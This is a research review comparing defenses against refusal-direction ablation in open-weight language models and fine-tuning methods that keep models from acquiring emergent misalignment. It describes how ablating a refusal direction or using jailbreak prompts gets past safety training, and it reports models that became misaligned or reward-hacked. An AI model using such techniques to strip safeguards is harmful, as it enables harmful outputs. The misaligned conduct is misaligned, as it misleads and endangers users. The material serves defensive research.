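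An attacker needs only one direction whose removal weakens refusal, but for a developer it matters whether the model holds other signals that refusal could use. Brugere and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B. The direction that best separated harmful from harmless requests sorted them perfectly, yet ablating it weakened refusal less than ablating the difference between the average activations for the two groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance with harmful requests, the harm score was 0.40 after ablating the best separator and 0.54 after ablating the difference in averages. The best separator already worked at the model's first layer, so it probably tracks what the request is about. A model can therefore represent harmfulness in ways that its refusals barely depend on, and training could teach it to use them.

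### Training refusal to survive ablation

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), the defense that Yu and colleagues propose, resembles latent adversarial training (LAT), but it always subtracts the refusal signal instead of searching for a damaging change. Let $H(x)$ be the activations on a harmful request $x$, let $R$ be the difference in averages at each layer, and let $y$ be a refusal. Training minimizes the average of

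$$-p\,\log P\big(y \mid x,\, H(x) - R\big) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log P\big(y \mid x,\, H(x)\big)$$

The model thus trains to refuse without the signal in a share $p$ of cases and with it in the rest. It also trains on helpful answers to harmless requests. Because the direction moves as the weights change, the method recalculates $R$ every four steps. This takes about 50% more forward passes than ordinary refusal training, while LAT takes 11 times as many.

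These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with the four kinds of jailbreak averaged:

| Version | Ablation succeeds | Jailbreak prompts succeed | Harmless requests answered | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.3% | 16.6% | 97.2% | 65.9% |
| Refusal training | 50.8% | 16.5% | 96.4% | 65.0% |
| LAT | 45.0% | 9.0% | 98.0% | 63.8% |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 7.8% | 97.6% | 65.2% |

LAT and ReFAT protected about equally well against attack prompts, but only ReFAT protected much against ablation. ReFAT also cut the success rate of ablation from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma-7B and from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral-7B. The comparison with LAT is rough, because Yu and colleagues didn't train a LAT model on the same data but used one released by Sheshadri and colleagues.

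Under ablation, the ReFAT model sometimes began cheerfully, as if about to comply, and then refused. Some jailbreaks still worked, often by getting the model to respond in another language or very informal English. The harmless instructions used to compute $R$ contained little text of either kind, so a more varied set might help.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested ablation against two similar defenses, tampering attack resistance (TAR) and SEAM, which aim to stop outsiders from fine-tuning a model for harm. On one set of harmful requests, ablation succeeded 85% of the time against the original Llama-3.1-8B, 73% against SEAM and 26% against TAR. On another set, it succeeded 62% of the time even against TAR, which had also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 68.0% to 47.4%. These rates are on the high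 side because the researchers counted a request as answered if any of many attack variants worked.

Their own defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), is named after "abliteration", a nickname for permanently ablating refusal. At each training step, ART simulates the most damaging ablation, computes an update that makes harmful answers less likely in the ablated copy, and applies that update to the real weights. Unlike ReFAT, which trains the ablated model to refuse, ART only trains it away from harmful answers.

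In Gemma 3 1B, ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but left that of harmful fine-tuning at about 77%. Adding ART to TAR brought the success rate to 67% for ablation and 43% for harmful fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt and conclude that truly robust safety will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

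*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) introduces a third defense, DeepRefusal, which ablates the refusal direction at random during training so that the model has to rebuild its refusal. After this training, ablation succeeded 0.2%, 36.9% and 0% of the time in the three models with reported figures. Most prompt attacks almost always failed, but one succeeded 73.5% of the time against the fourth model.

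### Hiding the direction from the attacker

Brugere and colleagues object that defenses such as ReFAT and ART leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart inside the model. An attacker can therefore estimate the direction again, for instance from other prompts. INSEP, short for inseparability, makes this estimate nearly worthless. It takes the difference-in-averages direction at each layer and measures how well it separates the two groups:

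$$d = \frac{(m_H - m_B)^2}{s_H^2 + s_B^2}$$

Here $m_H$ and $m_B$ are the average projections of harmful and benign requests onto the direction, and $s_H^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances. Before training, the averages in one layer of Llama-3.2-1B were 2.13 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.39 in each group, so $d$ was about 15. Training narrowed the gap to 0.09 and raised the standard deviation to 1.33, which reduced $d$ to about 0.002.

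Lowering $d$ alone could destroy refusal, so the full loss adds three terms for behavior:

$$L = \lambda_d \frac{d}{d_0} + \lambda_r \mathcal{R} + \lambda_c \mathcal{C} + \lambda_p \mathcal{P}$$

$d_0$ is the separation before training, and the $\lambda$s are weights. $\mathcal{R}$ trains the model to reproduce its original refusals, and $\mathcal{C}$ trains it to reproduce its original answers to harmless requests. $\mathcal{P}$ trains it to refuse a harmful request even when its reply already begins with words of agreement, which is close to training under activation. At each step, INSEP works on the prompts in a random batch that are still easiest to separate.

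A two-number example shows how INSEP differs from ReFAT. Suppose harmless requests sit at (0, 0), half of the harmful ones at (4, 3) and half at (4, −3). The harmless and harmful averages differ only in the first number, and the model refuses if that number is above 2. An attacker who ablates it ends refusal. ReFAT could teach the model to refuse also when the second number is far from 0 in either direction, so refusal would survive the ablation. INSEP would move the harmful requests to (0, 3) and (0, −3) and make refusal depend on the second number. The averages would then be equal, so an attacker couldn't find a direction to ablate by comparing them. An attacker who found the second number some other way could still end refusal in the INSEP model by ablating it, but would have to ablate both numbers in the ReFAT model.

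The real model, Llama-3.2-1B, also kept a usable signal after training. The attacker's direction sorted harmful from harmless requests no better than chance (0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the best linear classifier still scored 0.999. This is consistent with the theorem in *LEACE*, which requires the average activations for harmful and harmless requests to be exactly equal. A classifier can use even a tiny gap between the averages if the activations hardly vary in that direction. Ablating the direction this classifier used also failed to restore compliance, with a harm score of 0.036. INSEP is therefore a removal method only in a narrow sense, because it hides the concept from one kind of estimate but leaves it in the model.

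Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, hides the refusal direction without further training. The method, AMRA, edits the weights so that the refusal signal appears as small random vectors, and adjusts later layers to read them correctly. In Gemma-2-9B, it raised the refusal score after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3, while the intact model scored 7.1. Ablation still did considerable damage, and accuracy on a set of math problems dropped from 56.2% to 33.6%. Results for Llama-3-8B were better, with almost no loss of capability, but ablation had done less damage to that model even without AMRA.

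### The INSEP benchmark

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters: ReFAT, ART, AMRA, LAT, representation rerouting (which scrambles activations on harmful content) and Booster (which aims to block harmful fine-tuning). Four of their five attacks remove refusal from the weights, and the fifth starts the model's reply with words of agreement. The researchers trained each defense three times on each model and repeated three of the attacks three times on each trained model.

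A harm score alone can't rank these defenses, because a model that answers nothing causes no harm. LAT reached a harm score of 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B, but the model refused over 86% of harmless requests. The benchmark's main measure is therefore a product of three factors:

$$\text{composite} = (1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\, \text{directness},\, 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1,\, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_0}\right)$$

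Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. The last factor compares the model's MMLU score with that of the undefended model. Because the middle factor takes the lowest of its three values, good grammar can't make up for constant refusal. For Llama-3.2-1B, the calculation looks like this:

| Version | 1 − harm | Weakest behavior | MMLU retained | Composite |
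|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.400 | 0.940 | 1 | 0.376 |
| LAT | 0.997 | 0.132 | 0.66 | 0.087 |
| INSEP | 0.912 | 0.913 | 1 | 0.833 |

On this measure the LAT model is much worse than no defense at all. These are the averages over the eight models (seven for AMRA), including a version of the composite that counts only the most harmful attack on each model:

| Defense | Harm | Composite | Composite under the worst attack |
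|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| Undefended | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP had the highest composite score on every model. It also did best under the worst attack on every model except Mistral-7B, where representation rerouting did slightly better. The ranking of the other methods is much less certain. Without Llama-3.2-1B, LAT's average would be 0.578, above ART's 0.549 and representation rerouting's 0.534. LAT also looks far better against an average attack than against one chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

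ART's weakness on Llama-3.2-1B was evasion, with only 67% of replies addressing the question. In a check of 500 harmful prompts, at least 163 replies were non-answers to the effect that the model did not understand. When the researchers pressed further, none of these turned into a harmful answer. Training a model away from harmful answers without giving it anything to say instead would naturally produce this kind of evasion.

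ReFAT's result is the most puzzling. Under plain ablation, its average harm in the benchmark was 0.643, compared with 0.455 for undefended models, whereas Yu and colleagues had found a large improvement. The two studies share almost no models. A version of Mistral-7B appears in both, and on that model ReFAT reduced harm in the benchmark from 0.373 to 0.251. Perhaps ReFAT needs careful tuning for each model. Brugere and colleagues also retrained every defense themselves, so their implementation may have missed something.

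The researchers also retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method left out, which helps separate the effects of the two approaches. Under plain ablation, the harm score was 0.801 for the undefended model, 0.430 with only the behavior terms, and 0.052 with the full method. Training on behavior therefore accounted for about half of the reduction in harm, and reducing the separation accounted for most of the rest. Without the term that preserves helpful answers, harm fell further, but only because some of the models broke down.

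### How much weight the benchmark can bear

Brugere and colleagues designed both the winning defense, INSEP, and the test. Unlike most of its rivals, INSEP also trains against the fifth attack. This had little effect on the result, since without that attack INSEP's average composite is still 0.789, compared with 0.540 for the runner-up, ART.

Default settings are a bigger problem. The main comparison ran every defense as its developers had published it, even on models they had never tried. The researchers then searched for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B, training about 100 versions each of five defenses:

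| Defense | Default composite | Best composite after the search |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.949 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.459 | 0.763 |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.743 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.398 |

After a search for better settings, three rival methods came much closer to INSEP than the main comparison suggests, but none matched INSEP's score with its default settings. Each result from the search comes from a single trained model. Average scores can also hide a method's failure against one attack. The best version of representation rerouting had almost no harm under four attacks, but its harm score under plain ablation was 0.824. The search did not include LAT, so it is unknown how much LAT would improve with better settings.

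The attacks on INSEP were also limited. They re-estimated the refusal direction from the defended model, but mostly with prompts from the same public collections that INSEP trains on. A check with unrelated prompts on one model gave no sign that this overlap mattered. A broader version of the attacks raised the worst harm score on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Extending INSEP's training to cover this version lowered the score to 0.133.

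No attacker used optimization to search the defended model for whatever direction now controls refusal. The two-number example suggests that INSEP could be vulnerable to such a search, since refusal must still depend on something in the model. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge this gap in testing and say that INSEP makes attacks harder but not impossible.

The main benchmark also excludes attackers who fine-tune the model. In a small separate test on Llama-3.2-1B, after a short run of harmful fine-tuning, every defended model's harm score was within about 0.07 of the undefended model's 0.727, and INSEP's was 0.717. So for published weights, the choice among these defenses matters only against attackers who don't fine-tune.

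INSEP also has a drawback. With INSEP, Phi-4 refused about 22% of harmless test requests, while none of the undefended models refused more than about 10%.

### How LAT changes the refusal direction

LAT's poor results against ablation are surprising, since its adversary can push activations away from refusal during training. To look for an explanation, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared the original Llama-2-7B chat model with a LAT version and one trained against changes to its embeddings. For each version, they subtracted activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along the main directions.

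They had expected LAT to scatter the refusal signal, but it did the opposite. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the original and 49% in the version with embedding-level training. A more concentrated signal is easier to capture with a single direction. After the researchers ablated each model's own refusal direction, the models still refused this share of requests:

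| Version | Still refuses after ablation |
|---|---|
| Embedding-level adversarial training | 38.08% |
| Original | 20.38% |
| LAT | 16.92% |

The LAT model's direction also suppressed refusal in the other two models more than their own directions did. But the LAT model resisted directions taken from other models somewhat better. A developer who tested the LAT model only with a direction from the original model would therefore overestimate its safety.

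The evidence that LAT made matters worse is weak. The confidence intervals for the LAT model and the original overlap, and Abbas and colleagues tested only one old model, with LAT applied at a single layer. The evidence that LAT does little against ablation is stronger. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, it lowered the attack's success rate only from 53.3% to 45.0%. In the INSEP benchmark, harm under plain ablation averaged 0.436 with LAT and 0.455 without any defense. One likely reason is that LAT changes activations at only a few layers, so later layers can restore the refusal signal during training. They can't restore it when ablation is applied throughout the network, which is the case ReFAT trains for.

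### Attacks through the prompt

An attacker who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't ablate anything, and LAT does much better against this kind of attacker. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared LAT with a form of steering on four models and 12 kinds of jailbreak, seven of which were new to the steering method.

One defense compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak. It uses a statistical test to find the sparse autoencoder features that the jailbreak consistently changes, then shifts them back while the model runs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the jailbreaks had weakened all 25 top features, so the defense mostly restores a signal that the attack suppressed. Once the features and strength are fixed, the defense amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activations.

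Each cell below gives safety and then utility, both out of 100. Utility is the average of scores for general knowledge, following instructions and fluency. Mild steering is the safest setting at which none of these three scores drops by more than 10 points, and strong steering has no such limit.

| Model | Undefended | Mild steering | Strong steering | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 | 91.3 / 65.5 |
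| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 | 99.3 / 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

On Qwen, LAT beat mild steering on both safety and utility. On the two Gemma models, it improved safety far more than mild steering did, but with a moderate to large loss of utility. On Llama, it cut the instruction-following score from 84.5 to 17.4. Assogba and colleagues report that steering at an intermediate strength made Llama about as safe as LAT did, with much better utility. They used the same size limit for LAT's adversary on all four models, and a limit that suits Qwen may be too large for Llama.

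LAT had about twice as much training data as steering, so the comparison isn't even. A developer can adjust steering's strength at any time but has to retrain the model to change LAT's tradeoff. The utility score measures fluency on harmful requests, where representation rerouting is supposed to produce broken text, so that method's very low fluency on three of the models is weak evidence of how it affects ordinary users.

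The researchers also tested an attack that keeps rewriting its prompt based on the model's replies. It cut the undefended Llama model's safety score to 17. Steering raised the score to 67 while utility fell from 84.5 to 71.4, but the researchers did not test LAT against this attack. Yu and colleagues did, using the slightly older Llama-3-8B, and the attack succeeded 29.9% of the time against the original model, 20.7% against LAT and 11.5% against ReFAT.

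## During fine-tuning, is it better to remove a bad trait's direction or to switch it on?

Developers who fine-tune a model on flawed data can remove a bad trait's direction throughout training or add it throughout, then stop intervening once training ends. The two methods can be compared unusually closely because they can use the same direction, data and training. Although the interventions are opposites, both can keep a model from acquiring the trait. Adding the direction has done somewhat better on average, but the margin is uncertain and each method fails in some models.

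### Emergent misalignment

The usual test case is emergent misalignment, broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original result, in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. Most of this behavior disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The model therefore seems to learn from the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

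The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently after training on insecure code, and both had over 200 billion parameters. Bad medical advice had a stronger effect, making all 12 of the models they trained on it misaligned.

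The training method matters too. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt found emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights.

### Training with the direction ablated

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, introduced the removal method, CAFT for short. It has three steps:

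1. Find candidate directions. One way is to fine-tune the model normally and take the main directions in which its activations changed. Another is to use the features of a sparse autoencoder.
2. Read the texts that activate each candidate most strongly, and keep the candidates that seem to represent an unwanted concept. Some responded to text about crime, violence or secrecy.
3. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it on the same data, with the chosen directions ablated.

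The ablation runs inside the training computation, so it also removes these directions from the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights.

The researchers trained two models on insecure code. Ablating directions found in the activation changes reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. The researchers summarize the overall reduction as tenfold. Both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples left more misalignment at the same level of coding skill, so CAFT doesn't work merely by slowing learning. Ablating random directions reduced misalignment less than ablating the chosen ones.

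CAFT can also stop a model from relying on a misleading cue. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence's grammar, but in every training example the pronoun also matched a gender stereotype about the person's profession. On tests that reversed such cues, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases.

Like other removal methods, CAFT can fail if it misses a relevant direction, since training can use that direction instead. CAFT failed on a task that required separating two closely related points of grammar, because researchers couldn't isolate a feature for each. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used CAFT against the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations, but substantial bias remained in every model.

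Nadaf got a more complete result with directions taken from Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, with a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and the differences in activations gave a small set of directions. Ablating these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while ablating random directions left it at 27.5%.

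But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. Both scores came from the same alignment ratings, so a general improvement would automatically lower the narrow score. The experiment shows that ablation can prevent misalignment, but not that it can do so selectively. Ablating the same directions was much less effective in a model that was already misaligned, where it removed only 36% of the misalignment.

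### Training with the trait switched on

In preventative steering, the developer adds an unwanted trait's direction to the activations at every token during fine-tuning, instead of removing it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed this in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate (state made-up facts).

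A toy example shows why this can help. Suppose the training data fit best when a signal equals 4. Let $w$ be the part of the signal along the known direction, let $u$ be everything else that training could change to fit the data, and let $a$ be the amount the developer adds. Both $w$ and $u$ start at 0, and training changes them equally to minimize

$$L = (w + u + a - 4)^2$$

| Training | $w$ | $u$ | Signal afterwards, $w + u$ |
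|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ($a = 0$) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $w$ ablated | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Trait added ($a = 4$) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More trait added ($a = 6$) | −1 | −1 | −2 |

When steering supplies the trait during fine-tuning, the model can fit the data without building the trait into its weights. With ablation, the model still has to fit the data, and it does so through $u$. This is good if $u$ is the narrow skill the developer wants, and bad if $u$ is another version of the trait. But steering can also prevent the model from learning a skill that the developer wants.

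Chen and Arditi compared preventative steering with subtracting the vector after training, in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering* (2025). They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. To a model, a new fact resembles a made-up one, so this training can also make it more willing to hallucinate. Either method could bring hallucination back to its original score of about 20 out of 100, but at different costs:

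| Training | New facts answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | – |
| Vector subtracted after training | 37% | Substantially worse |
| Vector added during training | 79% | Preserved |

Subtracting a trait's direction has to be done for every answer, including the correct ones, while preventative steering ends when training does. Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on data that didn't encourage the traits, and MMLU scores barely changed.

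Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied how preventative steering works. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on openly malicious answers, which raised its "evil" score to 91.7 out of 100. With preventative steering, the score reached only 33.3. A random vector of the same size hardly helped, so the benefit depends on the vector's direction.

They also measured the cosine similarity between the evil direction and the change that training made to the activations. It was 0.0122 (towards the evil direction) without steering and −0.0214 (away from it) with steering. As in the last row of the toy example, the added vector supplied more of the trait than was needed to fit the data, so training moved the activations the other way. Once the researchers removed the vector, the model's activations lay less far along the evil direction than before fine-tuning. So although the method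 switches a trait on during fine-tuning, its effect on the finished model is closer to removal.

Preventative steering can even weaken a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already made malicious and continued training it on the same kind of data. Its evil score ended 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it.

The reversed push is only part of the explanation. Forcing the push along the evil direction to be negative, without any steering, lowered the score from 90.0 to 0.5 in a shorter training run. But removing the push along that direction left the score at 89.6, presumably because training could produce the trait in other ways. Preventative steering also sometimes failed even when the push changed as expected. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it lowered a hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

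To measure how much steering interfered with other learning, they trained models on malicious answers written entirely in capital letters. The model trained without steering wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, and the model trained with steering wrote 50.8%. Stronger steering almost eliminated the malice but also prevented the model from learning to write in capitals.

Preventative steering trains the model on flawed answers with the unwanted trait switched on, whereas LAT trains good behavior in that state. Preventative steering changes what the model has to learn from the data, but it gives no reason to expect the model to resist if a prompt or an attacker later activates the trait.

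### Shifted activations or blocked gradients?

CAFT has two effects. It changes the activations that later layers receive, and it blocks gradients along the chosen directions. Casademunt tested these effects separately in the two models from the original work, and the models gave different answers:

| Intervention during training | One model | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Change activations, let gradients through | Slightly worse than CAFT | No better than ordinary fine-tuning |
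| Block gradients, leave activations alone | Did not work | Most of CAFT's effect |
| Replace ablation with a constant push | Worked in the same direction as the ablation | Worked in the opposite direction |

The constant push may explain this. Setting a projection to 0 can raise or lower it. Suppose positive values mean misalignment. If the projection on the training data averages −2, ablation adds 2 on average and moves the activations towards misalignment, much as preventative steering does. If it averages 2, ablation moves them away from misalignment, so any benefit must come from the blocked gradients. Casademunt suggests that ablation worked as preventative steering in one model, and that it worked in the other despite its effect on activations.

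It is less clear why blocking gradients was enough in only one model. Perhaps that model had no other misaligned direction that was easy to learn. In the toy example, this would mean the only easy way to increase $u$ was to learn the narrow skill.

A constant push away from the trait should backfire, because training then has more to make up for. With $a = -2$, the signal in the toy example ends at 6. Drake and Eberstadt saw such a push backfire in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. According to Nadaf, steering away from the misaligned persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. Each figure comes from one training run.

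Removing a direction can also increase misalignment if the direction came from a model trained on different data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.48. Ablating the direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.30, but ablating a direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28. These ablations took place after training, but they suggest that CAFT's directions may not carry over from one dataset to another.

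Casademunt thinks preventative steering may be better for emergent misalignment, and ablation for a misleading cue such as gender. In emergent misalignment, the trait helps the model fit the data, so if its direction is removed, training will push the model to produce the trait another way. With gender, the developer wants the model to ignore the cue entirely, and adding a vector would only favor one gender.

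### Penalizing features during training

A developer can also let the model keep its existing features and penalize training only for strengthening the bad ones. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, took this approach with Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that caused misalignment when steered up in the original model and reduced it when steered down in a misaligned one. They chose 20, including some that worked in the reverse direction, and added a penalty to the training loss:

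$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \text{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$, and the subtraction is reversed for features that misalignment weakens. If a feature has strength 2 in the original model and 5 in the new one, it adds 9 to the sum. If its strength in the new model is 1, it adds nothing. The effect is similar to a cap at the original model's level, except that training enforces it, so nothing extra has to run after training.

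After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty on the features lowered this to 21%, and a very strong one lowered it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalized one brought misalignment down to 3% with almost no added incoherence. Penalizing the features also worked for other kinds of bad data. Across six subjects, one setting cut misalignment by an average of 93% and performance on the narrow task by only about 4%.

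These results come from a single pass through the data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the later layers were frozen, so changes to those layers weren't necessary for it. Copying the original model's activations into the penalized layer as the model wrote its answer removed the misalignment, so the bad signal must have been passing through that layer in features that weren't on the list.

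A second search found new features of this kind, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. CAFT has the same weakness, and longer training exposes it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their method achieves a better tradeoff than preventative steering, subtraction after training and several other methods, but they tuned and tested it themselves, and the comparison used only one pass through the data.

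### A safety audit of preventative steering

A trait's direction may overlap with whatever controls refusal, so steering could make a model less safe without changing its MMLU score. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested for this in three models. They fine-tuned each on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, and varied the strength of preventative steering. Attack success is the share of harmful requests on one benchmark that the model answered:

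| Model and training data | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering | Trait score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |
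| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |

Without steering, the trait scores were between 89 and 100. Steering against hallucination thus changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusal occurred at mild steering strengths, where the trait score was still above 96 in every model. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths.

The hallucination data badly damaged refusal, as the no-steering column shows. Steering may mainly have prevented that damage, so the large improvements probably don't mean that the vector makes models safer than they were originally. Steering against hallucination helped less on a separate set of unsafe prompts, where Qwen2.5-7B still complied with roughly 25–30% and Qwen2.5-14B with 37–43%.

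With the sycophancy data, the benchmarks gave different results. Llama became slightly easier to attack but complied with fewer of the separate unsafe prompts (about 6.5%, down from 8.5%). In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success did not change, while compliance with the unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The audit also found much weaker control of hallucination than Chen and Arditi did. Tang and colleagues steered at a single layer and trained on data designed to bring out the trait, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and trained on true facts. Preventative steering may need to be stronger or broader when the trait appears throughout the data.

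### Describing the trait in words

Inoculation prompting switches the trait on with text. During fine-tuning, the developer adds text that calls for the bad behavior, such as a statement that the assistant is malicious, and leaves it out afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result in which this lowered emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in production reinforcement learning, where the misalignment came from reward hacking.

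Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain steering and inoculation prompting in the same way. If the prompt or the added vector already makes the unwanted concept likely, it "explains away" that concept in the data, so training does less to make the model produce it everywhere.

The account fits prompts better than it fits strong steering. If a prompt or vector explains the bad data, the model should predict those data better while it is present. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts did lower the prediction loss, from 3.703 to 3.358. The steering vector raised it to 3.968 at the strength they used for defense. For a vector added at every token $t$ with strength $\alpha$,

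$$\frac{dL}{d\alpha} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L \cdot v$$

The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where training stops pushing the model towards the trait, and above that strength training pushes the model away from it. In the main experiment, the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, but the defense used a strength of 2 and kept improving at higher strengths. This may also explain why inoculation prompting lowered an already malicious model's evil score by only 0.7 points in the test where steering lowered it by 61.

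After inoculation prompting, prompts that resemble the training context can also still trigger the bad behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a related case in which GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with an educational explanation, seemed aligned on the standard questions but became misaligned when a prompt used a similar educational framing. Riché and colleagues found that even a prompt telling the model not to be malicious could bring back misalignment after inoculation. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts that restored more of the behavior produced activations closer to those under the inoculation prompt.

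Steering may leave fewer triggers of this kind. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani reports that steered models generally misbehaved less than inoculated ones when both were given the inoculation prompt after training, but that the two were about equal in a test based on reward hacking. A commenter objected that the misalignment tests used only eight questions, too few to support claims about differences of 1–2 percentage points.

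*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a follow-up to inoculation that trains good behavior while the trait is active. Developers give the inoculated model the inoculation prompt again and train it to answer as it would without the prompt. They could presumably do the same after preventative steering by adding the vector back and training on good answers.

### Comparing them directly

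Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine setups across five model families. Their training data combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one setup, the data was reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. This is a fairer test than training on insecure code, where the wanted behavior is itself a narrow form of the unwanted one, so a method that limits all learning can seem to block only the unwanted trait.

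Among the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting had the best tradeoffs on average, ahead of CAFT, but the confidence intervals were wide and the ranking changed from setup to setup. The researchers also chose CAFT's directions differently than its inventors did, by comparing the original model with one trained only on the unwanted trait. That should isolate the trait more cleanly, but it might miss directions that the model would use when trained on the real data.

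In three setups, a prompt could not reliably produce the unwanted trait, for instance because the model refused to write hate speech. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods there, CAFT was slightly better, and preventative steering worked in two of the three.

Riché and colleagues' own method also switches the trait on. It trains a small set of extra weights to produce the trait, attaches them during the main training and then discards them. On average, it suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than steering or inoculation prompting. It also left fewer triggers than inoculation prompting, but its simplest version kept less of the wanted trait.

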